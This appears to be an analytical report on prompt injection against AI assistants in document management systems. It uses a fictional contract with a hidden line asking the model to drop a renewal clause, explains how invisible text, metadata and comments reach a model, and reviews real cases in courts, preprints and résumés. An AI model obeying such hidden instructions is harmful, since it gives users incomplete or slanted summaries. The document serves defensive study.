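# Integrity of AI-generated outputs in document management systems when supplied text can steer the model

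## How an AI assistant in a document system builds its answers

A document management system is software that stores an organisation's files together with their versions, permissions, labels, retention rules and audit trail. Such systems appeared in the 1980s, when large companies and governments wanted to scan and index their paper, and organisations now use them to store contracts, invoices, personnel files and correspondence. Many systems distinguish drafts from records. Once somebody approves a file as a record, the system locks it against change and keeps it for as long as a retention rule requires. Users expect the file they open to be the one somebody saved, and expect the system to control and log who opens it.

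Vendors now build language models into document management systems. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In these systems, it summarises files, answers questions about them, extracts fields such as a supplier's name or an expiry date, labels files by type or sensitivity, and drafts new text.

The document management product M-Files has an assistant called Aino. According to M-Files, Aino summarises a selected document and answers questions about one document, whatever the user has in view, or the entire store. The user can copy the result or save it as metadata, the descriptive fields that the system keeps beside a file. iManage offers a similar assistant, Ask iManage, which also picks out people, organisations and clauses. In Microsoft's SharePoint, a user with the right permissions can write a question once and attach it to a column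 in a document library, and the model then answers it automatically for each file that arrives. Microsoft's *Overview of autofill columns* lists extraction, classification and summary as uses of this feature. Microsoft also lists separate SharePoint tools that write and rewrite pages.

The following fictional example applies throughout. A supplier uploads a 40-page contract to a buyer's document management system. Clause 14 renews the contract for three years unless the buyer gives notice 180 days before expiry. The supplier has also hidden a one-line request in the file to leave the renewal term out of the summary. An employee of the buyer then asks the assistant to summarize the contract. Apart from the hidden request, these events are routine in purchasing departments.

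### From file to answer

To answer questions that span many files, an assistant usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches a collection for relevant passages and then gives them to the model with the question. The software can skip the search when it summarizes one chosen file. Box, another document storage vendor, says its AI service starts handling a request by reading the content of the files the caller has listed. The other steps are much the same with or without a search.

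The software first extracts text from the file. A word-processor file stores its text more or less directly, but a scan holds only a picture of the page, so it needs optical character recognition (software that converts pictures of letters into text) before the model can use it. M-Files requires this step for using Aino on scanned documents. The search service described in Microsoft's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) in Azure AI Search* can do the conversion itself as it builds its index. The file's machine-readable text, called the text layer, can differ from what a person sees on the page, and the concealed line in the contract depends on that difference.

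Next, the software splits the text into passages because, according to Microsoft, models perform best with targeted pieces of a document. Microsoft offers a tool that follows headings and layout when it splits text. A 40-page contract might not need splitting for a summary, since Microsoft recommends a maximum of 65 pages for autofill columns and M-Files puts Aino's limit at about 100. Some tools split documents anyway. HU Berlin's *User documentation* describes a summariser, available to staff at Humboldt University in Berlin, that divides a document into sections and, for a large one, writes several partial summaries and combines them. If a tool handled the contract this way, the last pass might never receive clause 14 itself, only what an earlier pass had kept of it. The concealed line might also fall in a different section from the clause, and whether it had any effect could then depend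 on where the tool split the text.

To search across a collection, the software also indexes the passages. Microsoft 365 Copilot is Microsoft's assistant for Word, Outlook, SharePoint and its other office programs. Microsoft says Copilot's index stores text both by keyword and as vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that items of similar meaning lie close together. A user looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor can therefore find one that contains "elated" but not "praise". New files on SharePoint sites that at least two people can open enter the organisation-wide index daily, and changes to indexed files go in immediately. Administrators can exclude a whole site, but nobody has to approve a file before it becomes searchable. Copilot could be using the supplier's contract to answer colleagues' questions within about a day.

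The assistant searches with the permissions of the person who asked. Microsoft states that Copilot reaches only data that the signed-in user is authorised to access, and M-Files applies the same rule to Aino. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how developers who build their own assistant on top of SharePoint can copy each document's permissions into the search index and filter on them when a query arrives. These checks determine only whether the reader may see a file. If an employee may see a contract, it passes, regardless of who wrote its text or whether that person should have any influence over a summary.

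The software then assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model receives. It contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions about the model's role and manner), the user's request, and the passages or the file. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives an example in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, where one context contains an instruction to act as a concise financial assistant, an earlier exchange about a company's quarterly income, a new question about its cash flow, and two retrieved documents. For the contract, the prompt might consist of about a page of the vendor's instructions, one sentence from the employee, and forty pages from the supplier, who would then have written nearly all of the text.

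The model generates an answer from the prompt one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token depends on the whole prompt and on the answer so far. Copilot uses its index again for further processing before it returns the response, and Aino lists the source documents under its answer. The system may just show the answer on screen, or save it in a field that searches and workflows later use.

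### One stream of text

Combining the employee's sentence with the supplier's forty pages matters more because the model does not keep the two apart. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to the fact that the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the user's message reach the model as a single stream of tokens, and nothing at run time separates trusted instructions from untrusted content.

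Developers put tags around retrieved text to mark it off from the rest of the input, and they train models to give the developer's instructions priority over anything in a document that looks like an instruction. These measures can lower the odds that a model follows an instruction in a file. But the tags are more tokens in the same stream, and training produces a tendency, which is much weaker than a rule that the software enforces.

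Database programmers met a similar-looking problem decades ago. In SQL injection (SQL is the standard language for querying databases), an attacker types part of a database command into a field on a web page, and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine can never interpret that text as a command. NIST draws the same comparison and traces many of the weaknesses in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* calls the comparison dangerous. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote it in December 2025 after noticing that experienced web-security professionals were carrying over their old assumptions.

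The two positions differ less than they seem to, because NIST is describing the cause of prompt injection and David C is concerned with the remedy. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model has no such distinction and only predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries gave databases, and that organisations should aim to reduce its likelihood and impact. This hedged judgement applies to current language models as a class. Only testing can show how often an attack succeeds against a particular product.

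Documents contain many instructions that are not meant for the model. A contract may require the buyer to give notice, pay within a set number of days, and return a signed copy. An assistant has to report these requirements without acting on them. A filter that removed every instruction from the file would delete the notice requirement along with any hidden text meant to steer the model.

### Who can put text in front of the model

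Steering means changing a model's output by putting text where the model will read it. Many people without an account on the system can attempt it too.

| Who writes the text | How it can reach the prompt |
|---|---|
| Staff | Requests they type; files they upload or edit |
| Suppliers and other partners | Files they upload to a shared library or send as attachments |
| Members of the public | Forms, applications, complaints and reviews that the organisation files |
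| Email senders | Messages in an indexed mailbox, or messages that staff save to the system |
| Commenters | Comments inside a file, if the text extraction keeps them |
| Authors of file names and metadata | File and folder names, subject lines, descriptive fields |

Email is perhaps the easiest way for a stranger to get text to the assistant. Copilot's index covers the user's own mailbox, so Copilot can draw on a message that nobody has filed, and SharePoint's autofill columns accept saved emails as well as ordinary documents. iManage reports that answers about emails now include the subject, sender, recipients and date, and the sender can write anything in the subject line. Organisations can also use connectors to add third-party content to Copilot's index. Ahmed and colleagues assume an attacker who has no special access and uses only the legitimate channels through which reviews, support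 tickets and web pages enter a collection.

Microsoft describes the prompt for autofill columns as having two parts, the question and the content of the document. Only users with sufficient permissions may write or edit the question, but the content comes from whoever wrote the file. When Microsoft assessed the feature for risk, it prepared several hundred test cases, some with harmful questions and some with harmful documents. It scored the results for self-harm, hateful, violent and sexual content, which would not detect a summary that left out a renewal clause.

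Untrusted text is text that reaches the model from someone with no authority to direct the task. Because authority depends on the task, the same person can have it in one respect and lack it in another. The supplier is entitled to propose a three-year renewal in clause 14, and the buyer's summary should report that proposal, but the supplier has no authority to decide which clauses the summary mentions.

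### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means steering a model with text that it treats as an instruction. It is direct if someone types the text into the request, and indirect if the text arrives inside a document or other data. The term dates from 2022. Ahmed and colleagues credit it to Simon Willison, who used it to describe applications in which a user's input overrode the developer's instructions. They also credit Greshake and colleagues with introducing the indirect form.

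David C's illustration of the indirect form resembles the contract example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The mechanism is the same in both cases, although the candidate wants something added to the output and the supplier wants something left out.

NIST distinguishes direct from indirect injection by who mounts the attack. The attacker is the model's user in direct injection and a third party in indirect injection, where the user is often the victim. Most of the danger in a document system therefore comes from indirect injection, though an employee could also type instructions that slant a summary and then pass it to a manager as the assistant's neutral work. If the buyer's employee pasted the contract into the chat box, the concealed line would arrive inside the employee's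 request and look like direct injection. Under NIST's test it would still be indirect, because the supplier wrote it and the employee is the target.

An instruction typed into a conversation affects only that conversation, unless somebody saves or forwards the result. A document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, and its author may have added it long before anyone asks. NIST lists arbitrarily incorrect summaries and the suppression of particular information sources among the effects that researchers have already demonstrated through indirect injection.

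Text can steer a model even when nobody intends harm. The security organisation OWASP publishes a widely used ranking of risks in language-model applications. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a company that puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written by AI. An applicant who does not know about the instruction uses a model to improve a CV and triggers the detection. False information can also steer a model without any instruction. For example, a supplier could upload a plausible but false note on the contract's terms for the assistant's search to find. This is planted content, and a model that ignored every instruction in every file could still repeat it.

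In the contract example, the document management system's older safeguards all work as intended. The stored file is exactly what the supplier uploaded and still contains clause 14. The employee had permission to read the file. The audit trail records an upload by a known supplier and a read by an authorised employee, as it would for any other contract.

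## What it means for an output to have integrity

An auditor who inspected the buyer's system after the supplier's upload could truthfully report that the contract's integrity was intact, even though the employee's summary omitted the renewal clause. People use "integrity" for at least five different properties, and the auditor's report covers only those of the stored file.

| Property | What it requires | In the contract example |
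|---|---|---|
| The file is unaltered | The stored bytes match what the supplier uploaded | Holds |
| The record is trustworthy | The file is what it purports to be, and people can find it and use it as evidence | Holds |
| The output is faithful | The summary agrees with the contract it claims to report | Holds for every sentence in the summary |
| The output is true | The summary agrees with the facts | Holds if the contract's own statements are true |
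| The output is complete for its purpose | The summary leaves out nothing that matters to the task | Fails |

### The file and the record

Software can check whether a file has changed. When the supplier uploads the contract, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's bytes, which it can recompute at any later date. Changing a single comma would produce a different hash. The audit trail records who opened or replaced the file, and when. But the hidden line was in the file from the start, so these measures preserve it just as well as they preserve clause 14.

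Records managers ask for more than an unchanged file. The international records management standard ISO 15489, *Information and documentation* (2016), lists four characteristics of an authoritative record: authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. A record is authentic if someone can prove that it is what it purports to be, and that the named sender created or sent it at the stated time. It is reliable if people can trust its contents as a full and accurate account of the transactions or facts it documents. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record* describes a record as having integrity if it is complete and unaltered, with any authorised additions marked and traceable, and as usable if people can locate, retrieve and present it in good time.

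The contract has all four characteristics. The supplier sent it on the date shown, it sets out the offered terms in full, nobody has changed it since, and the employee found it within seconds.

A looser definition of record integrity gives the same result. According to the glossary of the Society of American Archivists, an electronic record is essentially uncorrupted if its intended message is unaltered, even if some bits have changed. Archivists need this latitude when they convert old files to new formats. The contract meets this definition because anyone who opens it can still read its message, including the renewal, but the employee has read only the summary.

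A defective summary can damage the record itself if the employee saves it as metadata, which some assistants allow. ISO counts metadata as an essential component of any record, so the summary becomes part of the contract's record, and the record as a whole is no longer a full and accurate account.

### Faithfulness, truth and completeness

An output is faithful if it agrees with the source it is meant to report, whether or not the source is true. Suppose a contract states that the supplier holds a current safety certificate, but the certificate lapsed in March. A summary that attributes this statement to the contract is faithful, although the statement is false. If the model's training data had mentioned the lapse and the model wrote that the supplier has no current certificate, the sentence would be true but unfaithful, because nothing in the contract supports it.

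Completeness depends on the purpose. A summary for the manager who decides whether to sign must include clause 14, but a list of delivery addresses for the warehouse can leave it out. As a workable test, an omission is material if someone doing the task would probably act differently on learning the missing fact. The supplier's hidden line affects only completeness. Every sentence left in the summary may be faithful and true, so checking each one against the contract would not reveal the omission.

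Output integrity, as defined here, requires faithfulness and completeness but not truth. An assistant that has only the contract cannot find out whether a certificate has lapsed, and the buyer has other ways to check. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote at MITRE for the US Air Force, is a precedent for leaving truth out. It compares a computer system with a person of integrity, who behaves consistently by some standard, whether or not that standard is good.

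Because the definition doesn't require truth, an output can have integrity and still mislead a reader who takes the supplier's claims as established. The definition limits this risk by requiring the output to be faithful to *authorised* sources, meaning those that the organisation or the person asking has accepted for the task. The supplier's contract is an authorised source for what the supplier proposes, but not for whether the supplier's certificate is valid.

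### Biba's rule against upward flow

Biba started from the premise that secrecy rules cannot protect integrity. MITRE gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes that many people need to read for unimportant purposes. Military logistics depend on the same database in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single secrecy level cannot express both requirements. Document permissions have a similar gap because they control only who may read a contract.

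The model divides a system into subjects, such as running programs, and objects, such as files. Each has an integrity level, written *il*. An object's level reflects the damage that sabotage of it could do, and a subject's level reflects how far the organisation trusts the user behind it. The strictest version of the model has three rules:

- A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
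- A subject *s* may modify an object *o* only if il(o) ≤ il(s).
- A subject *s₁* may call on another subject *s₂* only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁).

If a program reads one file and then writes to another, the rules on reading and modifying require il(second file) ≤ il(program) ≤ il(first file). The same ordering holds along any chain of programs and files, so low-integrity information cannot reach a high-integrity file.

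Suppose the supplier's contract has level L and the buyer's register of contract terms has a higher level H. The assistant needs a level no higher than L to read the contract and at least H to write to the register. No level meets both requirements, so the strict rules prevent the assistant from doing its ordinary work, whether or not the contract contains a hidden line.

MITRE also described more permissive versions. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the lowest object it has read. An assistant that opened the contract would lose the right to update the register until somebody restarted it. MITRE called the policy's behaviour in practice "rather disagreeable". A variant lowers the level of whatever the program writes, which makes a bad modification apparent but does not prevent it. MITRE thought the variant unsuitable because careless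 use would reduce everything in the system to the lowest level. That would probably happen quickly in a document system full of suppliers' files and letters from the public.

The ring policy leaves integrity levels fixed, allows programs to read anything, and restricts only what they may modify. Each program must therefore validate what it reads. Today's document assistants are closest to this policy, and they rely on the model for much of the validation.

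### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Businesses have to accept information from outsiders and act on it, so they need a legitimate way to move that information from low trust to high. Clark and Wilson (1987) noted in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that most discussions of computer security were about disclosure, whereas the main concern in business data processing is data integrity. They based their integrity policy on commercial practice.

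The policy separates constrained data, which the organisation vouches for, from unconstrained data, such as anything a customer types. Only approved procedures may change constrained data, and somebody must certify that each procedure leaves the data in a valid state. A procedure that accepts unconstrained data must also either carry out a valid transformation or reject the input, whatever that input is. An order form can do this by accepting an order only if the product code exists and the quantity is a positive whole number.

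Specialists did not settle on one model of integrity at the time. NIST published the report of an October 1987 workshop held in response to this work. One of the position papers discussed implementing the policy with existing technology, and another offered an alternative to hierarchical policies, which include Biba's.

A model that summarises the supplier's contract takes unconstrained input and produces text that staff may treat as the buyer's own account of the deal. Nobody has certified, or currently knows how to certify, that it does this correctly for every possible file. Software around the model can check the form of some answers. If the assistant extracts the notice period, for example, a rule can reject anything other than a whole number of days, but it would accept either 30 or 180, regardless of which is in the contract. Software can check even less of a free-text summary.

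A clerk who writes summaries by hand has no such certificate either, but would probably report a hidden request from the supplier, knowing that suppliers have no say in the buyer's summaries. Clark and Wilson also relied on dividing work between people, so that no one person could carry out every step of a transaction. A better objection is that a summary need not count as trusted content at all. If the employee treats it as a lead and reads clause 14 before acting, no unverified text has become trusted. The breach occurs when a person or a workflow relies on the summary without that check, and much of the reason to have a summary is to save people from reading the contract.

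### From noninterference to a weaker condition

Noninterference defines separation by its effects, without assigning levels or certifying procedures. According to SRI, the research institute where computer scientists developed the theory, one domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs the other later sees. *Noninterference*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, presents the idea from a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer. To test whether one group of users interferes with another, one can delete the first group's commands from the history of all users' actions and check whether the second group would still see exactly the same outputs.

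To apply this to an assistant, write the output as

y = M(s, q, d)

where *M* is the model, *s* the system instructions, *q* the user's request, *d* the documents and *y* the output. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for AI agents, uses a similar expression with an added random element, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The expression keeps *s*, *q* and *d* apart, although the model receives them as one stream of tokens.

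Full noninterference between documents and output would require M(s, q, d) = M(s, q, d′) for any two documents *d* and *d′*, or at least the same distribution of answers. The model would have to summarise the contract and a canteen menu in the same way. No useful summariser can meet this condition, because a summary has to depend on *d*.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) is a formal treatment of how information flows through AI agents. Garby observes that systems often relax their own guarantee to stay usable, and that reviewers must scrutinise this relaxation. Some designers keep a strict proof for a narrow part of the system. Garby cites FIDES, whose noninterference theorem covers one particular agent loop with a fixed control structure. Such a theorem can help control an agent's actions, but it helps less with a summary, which has to come from the untrusted text itself.

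For summaries and answers, a suitable relaxation is to let *d* alter *y* only as evidence about *d*'s own content. A summary of the contract may report a three-year renewal because clause 14 is evidence that the contract contains one. The hidden line telling the model to omit the renewal must not cause the summary to leave it out, since that instruction is not evidence that clause 14 is absent.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) defines the closest published condition, "Judgment Integrity", which requires that an agent's decision depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data and stay the same under every task-irrelevant change. Its example is an agent that reviews a submitted paper. If δ is the hidden line in the contract, M(s, q, d) and M(s, q, d + δ) should be equivalent summaries.

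The two conditions can lead to different judgments of the same output. If the assistant noticed the hidden line and added a warning about it, the summary would differ from that of a clean contract. Under a strict reading of invariance, this would be a failure unless the tester treated the hidden line as relevant to the task. Under the evidence condition, the warning is acceptable because the line is evidence that the file contains a concealed request, as long as the assistant does not also obey it.

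Limiting the influence of *d* is not enough. Hidden text could not affect a model that answered every request with "This is a contract", but the model would be useless. An output therefore has integrity for a given task if it is faithful to its authorised sources, omits nothing material to the task, and is influenced by supplied text only in ways the task permits. The last requirement can fail even when the other two are met. For example, if a hidden line asks for an enthusiastic tone, the model might write a glowing summary that reports every clause correctly. The summary would be faithful and complete, but the supplier would have influenced its tone without permission.

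### Why the condition resists formal checking

A program can enforce Biba's rules without reading any file, because it only has to compare two labels. The evidence condition depends on what the text means, so a checker must work out which parts of the contract bear on the request and what they support. That is most of the work of writing the summary, so a checker that could do it reliably for every file would be a better summariser than the one it was checking.

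"Return a signed copy within ten days" is a term to report if it is part of a contract and meant for the buyer, but an attempt to steer the model if it is hidden text meant for an assistant that can send documents. No list of forbidden phrases can capture this difference, because it depends on the task and on who is addressing whom.

Outputs are also difficult to compare because two good summaries of the same contract will differ in wording. A checker has to compare their meanings and allow for random variation between runs. The condition covers every possible change to the document, but any test can cover only a limited number. With a real upload, the buyer usually has no clean copy and does not know which line to remove to make one. A tester can avoid this last problem by planting the line in a known document, and can then measure the condition by sampling but not prove it.

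### Hard cases

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a contract. Visible text on its first page states that the supplier has never missed a delivery, but the buyer's own logs show three late ones. The summary has integrity if it reads "The supplier states that it has never missed a delivery". Dropping "the supplier states that" would break that integrity by presenting the claim as fact, when the contract is only evidence of what the supplier claims. Integrity also depends on the task. If the employee had instead asked whether the supplier was reliable, and the delivery logs were among the authorised sources, leaving out the late deliveries would be a material omission.

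Suppose an employee asks how to close a case, and a procedure manual includes an instruction for staff to remove duplicates first. The assistant should report that step, using the manual as evidence of what the procedure is. Drafting is harder because a file may properly control part of the output. If the employee asks for a letter that follows a template, the template's instructions should determine the layout, because the employee has delegated that part of the task to the file. The template's influence is permitted only as far as that delegation goes, so a line telling the assistant to copy in an outside address would need separate authorization. So would a line in the manual addressed to assistants, such as a demand that every summary include a certain warning. Someone with authority over summaries can put that demand in the system instructions, where its origin is clear.

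Suppose a supplier submits a document that shows a notice period of 180 days on the page but has an invisible sentence in its text layer giving 30. If the model reports 30 days, its output matches some of the text it received but contradicts what anyone would read on the page. The Digital Preservation Coalition counts the way a record was presented to users as part of its structure, and Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records* treats intact structure as an aspect of integrity. Text extraction often discards the colour, size and position that made the sentence invisible, so the model may receive a copy that lacks integrity even when the original record is intact.

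The authorised source should therefore normally be the document as a person would see it, and by that standard the summary with 30 days lacks integrity. There are exceptions, since a picture's text description is legitimate even though most readers can't see it, and a reviewer may need a spreadsheet's hidden rows. An organisation has to decide which form of a file is authoritative for each task, and an assistant that uses anything outside that form should identify it as hidden.

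An output can lack integrity even when nobody steers the model. Suppose the supplier hides nothing, but the model drops clause 14, perhaps because the software split the contract in an awkward place. The output is then incomplete. Biba's model does not cover such errors. MITRE assumed that each program had already been shown to behave properly, and left faults inside a program to program verification. Purdue University's *Integrity*, lecture notes on Biba's model, explains that integrity always requires some trust in the program, because a program can introduce bad information without having read any, whereas it cannot leak a secret it has not read. Language models have no verification of the kind MITRE relied on.

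The missing clause does the employee the same harm whether the model left it out by accident or the supplier caused the omission, and the employee cannot tell which happened from the summary alone. The cause matters for estimating risk, because accidental errors affect all kinds of clauses, including many unimportant ones, while a supplier picks the clause it gains most from hiding. A low average error rate in ordinary use is therefore little evidence that the system is safe from deliberate attacks.

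**An employee who steers the summary.** This time the employee favours the supplier, asks for a summary that emphasises the price and omits the renewal, and files the result in the contract register as "AI summary". The contract contains no hidden text, and the model does what an authorised user asked. Most work on indirect injection does not address this case. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), for example, treats the prompt as trusted and only the data as untrusted, so a filter built on that assumption would have nothing to remove.

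The definition still applies if the reader judges an output against the task it is presented as answering. A manager who opens the register takes the summary to be M(s, q₀, d), where *q₀* is a neutral request, but it is actually M(s, q₁, d), where *q₁* is the employee's slanted request. The text might be acceptable as a briefing note for the employee's own use, but as a neutral summary it omits something material, and the employee had no authority to decide that neutral summaries should omit it. The filed summary also lacks authenticity in ISO's sense because it isn't what it purports to be, even though the audit trail would correctly show that the assistant generated it.

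The employee could have written a slanted memo by hand, but colleagues would have read it with its author's interests in mind. The "AI summary" label removes that caution. Fixing the question in advance prevents users from slanting a summary through their request, and SharePoint's autofill columns do this for everyone without permission to edit them. Another remedy is to store the request with the output as part of its provenance, the record of which sources, model, settings and people produced it. The manager could then see that the employee had asked the model to leave out the renewal.

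## Instructions hidden in documents

The supplier's hidden line works because the assistant receives text that the employee can't see. This can happen in a PDF, a common format for contracts and academic papers, because the file stores the wording of a page separately from its appearance. *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains that a PDF builds its text from text objects, each of which holds some characters, their place on the page, and settings such as font and size. A viewer uses all of this to draw the page. Text-extraction software collects the characters and uses their positions mainly to work out the reading order. If the settings make the characters invisible, the viewer shows a blank space, but the software still collects the words.

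### How the text layer and the page come apart

| Where the text is | What a person sees | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible styling, such as white letters on white paper or tiny type | Nothing, or a little extra white space | When the software extracts text |
| Off the edge of the page, or behind another element | Nothing | When the software extracts text without checking where it sits |
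| Metadata, such as the title or keywords | Nothing, unless the person opens the file's properties | When the software adds metadata to the index or prompt |
| Comments | A note in the margin, if the viewer displays comments | When the extraction keeps comments |
| Inside an image | Often visible, but easy to overlook | When the software runs character recognition or gives the model the picture |

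A product's exposure therefore depends on how it reads files. According to Ma and colleagues, chatbots commonly extract text and skip images, charts and diagrams, because this costs less than having a model look at every page. A chatbot that does this would receive the supplier's white-on-white line but miss a sentence inside a logo. A product that gave the model only a picture of each page would do the reverse.

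Hidden text is not proof of an attack. When an office scans a paper contract, the software often lays invisible text over the image to make it searchable. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built software to find concealed text in résumés. It raised false alarms over decorative lettering in the background colour, watermark fragments left by conversion tools, and oddly formatted headers and footers.

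Organisations also file web pages and emails, which can also contain text that people don't see. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known attack phrases and added results from two internet-scanning services. They confirmed about 15,300 instructions aimed at AI systems, about 70% of which were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata.

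### Why a model may follow a hidden line

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that someone with no access to an application could steer it by placing instructions in material it was likely to retrieve.

A model may follow an instruction hidden in a document because developers train models to act on requests, and a request inside a contract can look much like one from the user when both arrive in a single stream of text. Text extraction also removes visual cues that would make a person suspicious, such as white type, so the hidden line reaches the model as the same plain text as the rest of the contract.

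Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing hidden instructions, with each page supplied in one of four formats. Some of the smaller models followed the instruction in up to 8% of trials when the page was supplied as plain text, but the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. The markup probably helps because it identifies a sentence as part of a comment or a metadata field.

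Several ordinary features of document software can also weaken or remove a hidden line. Ma and colleagues describe chatbots that cut off the end of an overlong file and delete repeated text, headers and watermarks. The model might never receive the supplier's line if it is on page 39 or in a passage that the search doesn't select. A long document can also dilute a short instruction that the model does receive, which Ma and colleagues consider a bigger obstacle in academic papers than in résumés.

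The position of a hidden instruction matters even when the model receives the whole file. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) found in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* that hidden instructions near the start of a manuscript consistently had more influence than later ones. Parsing can also weaken an instruction. Recruitment software often sorts a résumé into fields for skills, experience and education before scoring it, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that a bare request to hire the applicant gets lost at that stage.

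The buyer should not count on any of this for protection, because the supplier decides where the line goes in the file and the vendor may change how its product reads files in the next update. These effects also mean that a test on short files could be a poor guide to what happens with a 40-page contract, and that the same line may work in one product and fail in another.

### Insertion, omission and tilt

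When a hidden instruction works, it can make the model put a false statement in the summary, leave out a material fact, or bias a judgement. The employee is much more likely to notice some of these than others.

If the summary falsely states that the supplier may not raise its prices by more than 2% a year, the employee at least has something to look up, and can read the pricing clause and find no such cap on the page. A keyword search is less reliable, because PDF viewers also use the text layer for searches. If the supplier has hidden a sentence about a 2% cap, the search will find it and highlight what looks like an empty patch of the page. An alert reader would find that strange, but a hurried one might count it as a match.

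If a summary omits the renewal term, it gives the employee no claim to check, so they can notice the omission only if they read the contract or already expect a renewal term. A buyer could help by requiring every summary to have a line headed "Renewal". To leave out the term, the model would then have to leave the line blank, which is conspicuous, or falsely state that there is no renewal term, which is easy to check.

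A biased judgement is hard to notice for a different reason. If the summary calls the contract "standard and low-risk", no clause states how risky the contract is, so the employee can check the description only by assessing the risk themselves, which they asked for a summary partly to avoid. They might notice gushing praise, but would probably take mild approval for the assistant's usual manner. If the assistant ranks several suppliers' bids, the employee may see only the order, and bias towards one bidder also harms all the others.

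One hidden line can have more than one of these effects. For example, a request to describe the contract favourably could cause the model to leave out the renewal clause, even if the request doesn't mention renewal.

### Attempts in courts, journals and hiring

In July 2026 a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against a bariatric surgery company filed a motion with white three-point text scattered through it, as Koebler reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026). The hidden text was an instruction to any AI model that received the motion to agree with it. The court noticed because the motion had more white space than his other filings.

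*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length. After the court ordered the plaintiff to explain himself and warned him about concealing text, he hid more in later filings, including a greeting on the morning of the hearing. He said he had been auditing the court's AI systems. The judge did not believe him and on 6 August withdrew his permission to file electronically, so he must now file on paper.

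Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that the hidden text had no effect on any ruling because the court does not use AI to review filings. The judge had denied the motion after reading a printed copy, and he imposed the sanction for the attempt. He reasoned that the integrity of a filing rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". This supports treating the visible page as the authoritative form of a document. The judge also observed that an opponent's documents, a witness statement or an expert report could carry hidden text in the same way.

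The Connecticut decision cites a Brazilian case that is closer to the buyer's situation, because the court there did use an AI tool. Mondaq reports that in May 2026 a regional labour court sanctioned lawyers who had hidden white text to manipulate its docketing software.

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Peer reviewers advise a journal or conference on whether to publish, and some of them give the manuscript to a chatbot. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 affected papers and sorted the hidden text into four types, from a simple request for a positive review to a detailed set of evaluation criteria. *Search Engine Journal*, a trade publication for search marketers, describes one paper whose hidden text asked the model to be positive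 and leave out any negatives.

Lin thinks 18 papers is probably an undercount. He found them by searching for stock phrases, which would miss unusual wording. An author could also hide text in the version sent to reviewers and delete it before making the paper public. Some authors claimed that their instructions were traps for reviewers who improperly used AI. Lin rejected this defence because the instructions served the authors' own interests, and authors setting a genuine trap could have instructed the model to refuse the review.

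The résumé study by Zhang and colleagues gives the best idea of how common hidden text is in one kind of business document. They examined 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to 2019. The detection software first looked for text that was too small, too close to the background colour or otherwise invisible, then had a language model judge whether the hidden passage was meant to manipulate. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

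The study describes this figure as a conservative lower bound, but it could be too high or too low. Manual checks suggested that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms. The team also examined 100 résumés that had passed two detectors and found no hidden text. However, a sample of 100 cannot rule out a miss rate of 2% or 3%, which would mean more missed résumés than flagged ones.

More important for the supplier's contract, over 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Those applicants had hidden lists of skills, invented experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues call all of this prompt injection, but under this report's narrower definition, hidden skills are planted content. About 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained an instruction.

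Applicants were also hiding keywords before employers commonly used language models to screen them. In the applicant-tracking data, the share of résumés flagged was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The estimated monthly number of flagged résumés in the matching product still kept growing, because more people were applying. Many of the flagged applicants were probably trying to fool keyword matching.

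### Evidence that hidden instructions work

None of these cases demonstrates a successful attack. The Connecticut court had no AI tool for the instructions to steer. Lin's report on the preprints did not investigate whether the hidden requests worked, as Keuper (2025) notes in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*. Zhang and colleagues had no hiring decisions to examine, and they chose not to test attacks on live systems because the tests might harm applicants.

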